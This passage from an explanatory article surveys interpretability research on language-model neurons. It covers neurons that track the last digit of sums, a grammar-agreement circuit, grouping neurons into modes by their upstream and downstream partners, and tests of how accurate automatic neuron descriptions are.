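The same paper includes a trace of addition that depends less on hand-picked descriptions. Arora and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer.

Each of the ten digits had at least one such neuron. In pairs where one sum ended in the neuron's digit and the other didn't, the neuron's scores distinguished the two at least 90% of the time. For sums ending in 1, the best neuron's scores did so 99.9% of the time.

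In a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons, some could match almost any pattern by chance. To check for this, Arora and colleagues ran the same search for the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which plays no part in ordinary decimal addition. No neuron's scores tracked it much better than chance, which makes the evidence for the last-digit neurons much more convincing.

The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. One neuron that tracked sums ending in 7 had a description about years and US presidents, with 2017 and 1797 as examples. In hindsight, it is a clue that both years end in 7, but someone choosing neurons by their descriptions would probably have skipped this one. The Texas circuit may have left out useful neurons for the same reason.

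A grammar circuit from the paper also shows where in the sentence the neurons act. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should predict "have" rather than "has". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, they were mostly in very late layers and responded to the form of the verb. This fits the idea that attention moves the subject's grammatical number to "cars". But RelP freezes the attention weights, so these scores can't show which neurons made the heads attend to "secretaries" instead of "cars".

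### Grouping neurons by their partners

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They developed ADAG, released in April 2026, largely to solve this problem. It automates the whole process of tracing a circuit, grouping its neurons and describing the groups. It also divides each neuron's activation among the words of the prompt, so a researcher doesn't have to rely on the neurons' descriptions to see whether two of them respond to the same words.

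Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a single neuron each time it is active, and which later neurons use its output. They then group the occasions with similar earlier and later neurons into modes. One neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Dreyer and colleagues similarly separated a neuron's roles by what drives it, but they looked only at the layer below. Tigges and colleagues also use what happens downstream, so two occasions can belong to different modes because the same activation affects later neurons differently.

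Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles. If most neurons have one main set of partners, traces from the same late neuron should broadly agree across the inputs that activate it strongly, so averaging them would be reasonable. For a neuron with several modes, the researcher should average within each mode, because an overall average would mix separate sets of causes.

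In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit typically belonged to the circuit for the whole task. This need not conflict with the previous result, because those circuits explained the output, and two prompts can rely on different late neurons even if each late neuron always has the same partners.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions of the neurons were accurate. From a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, most of which has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The language model could also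 write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

These results show that researchers can often predict when a neuron will be active. They support the modes only indirectly, because a good description of the text that activates a late neuron may not identify the early neurons that drive it.
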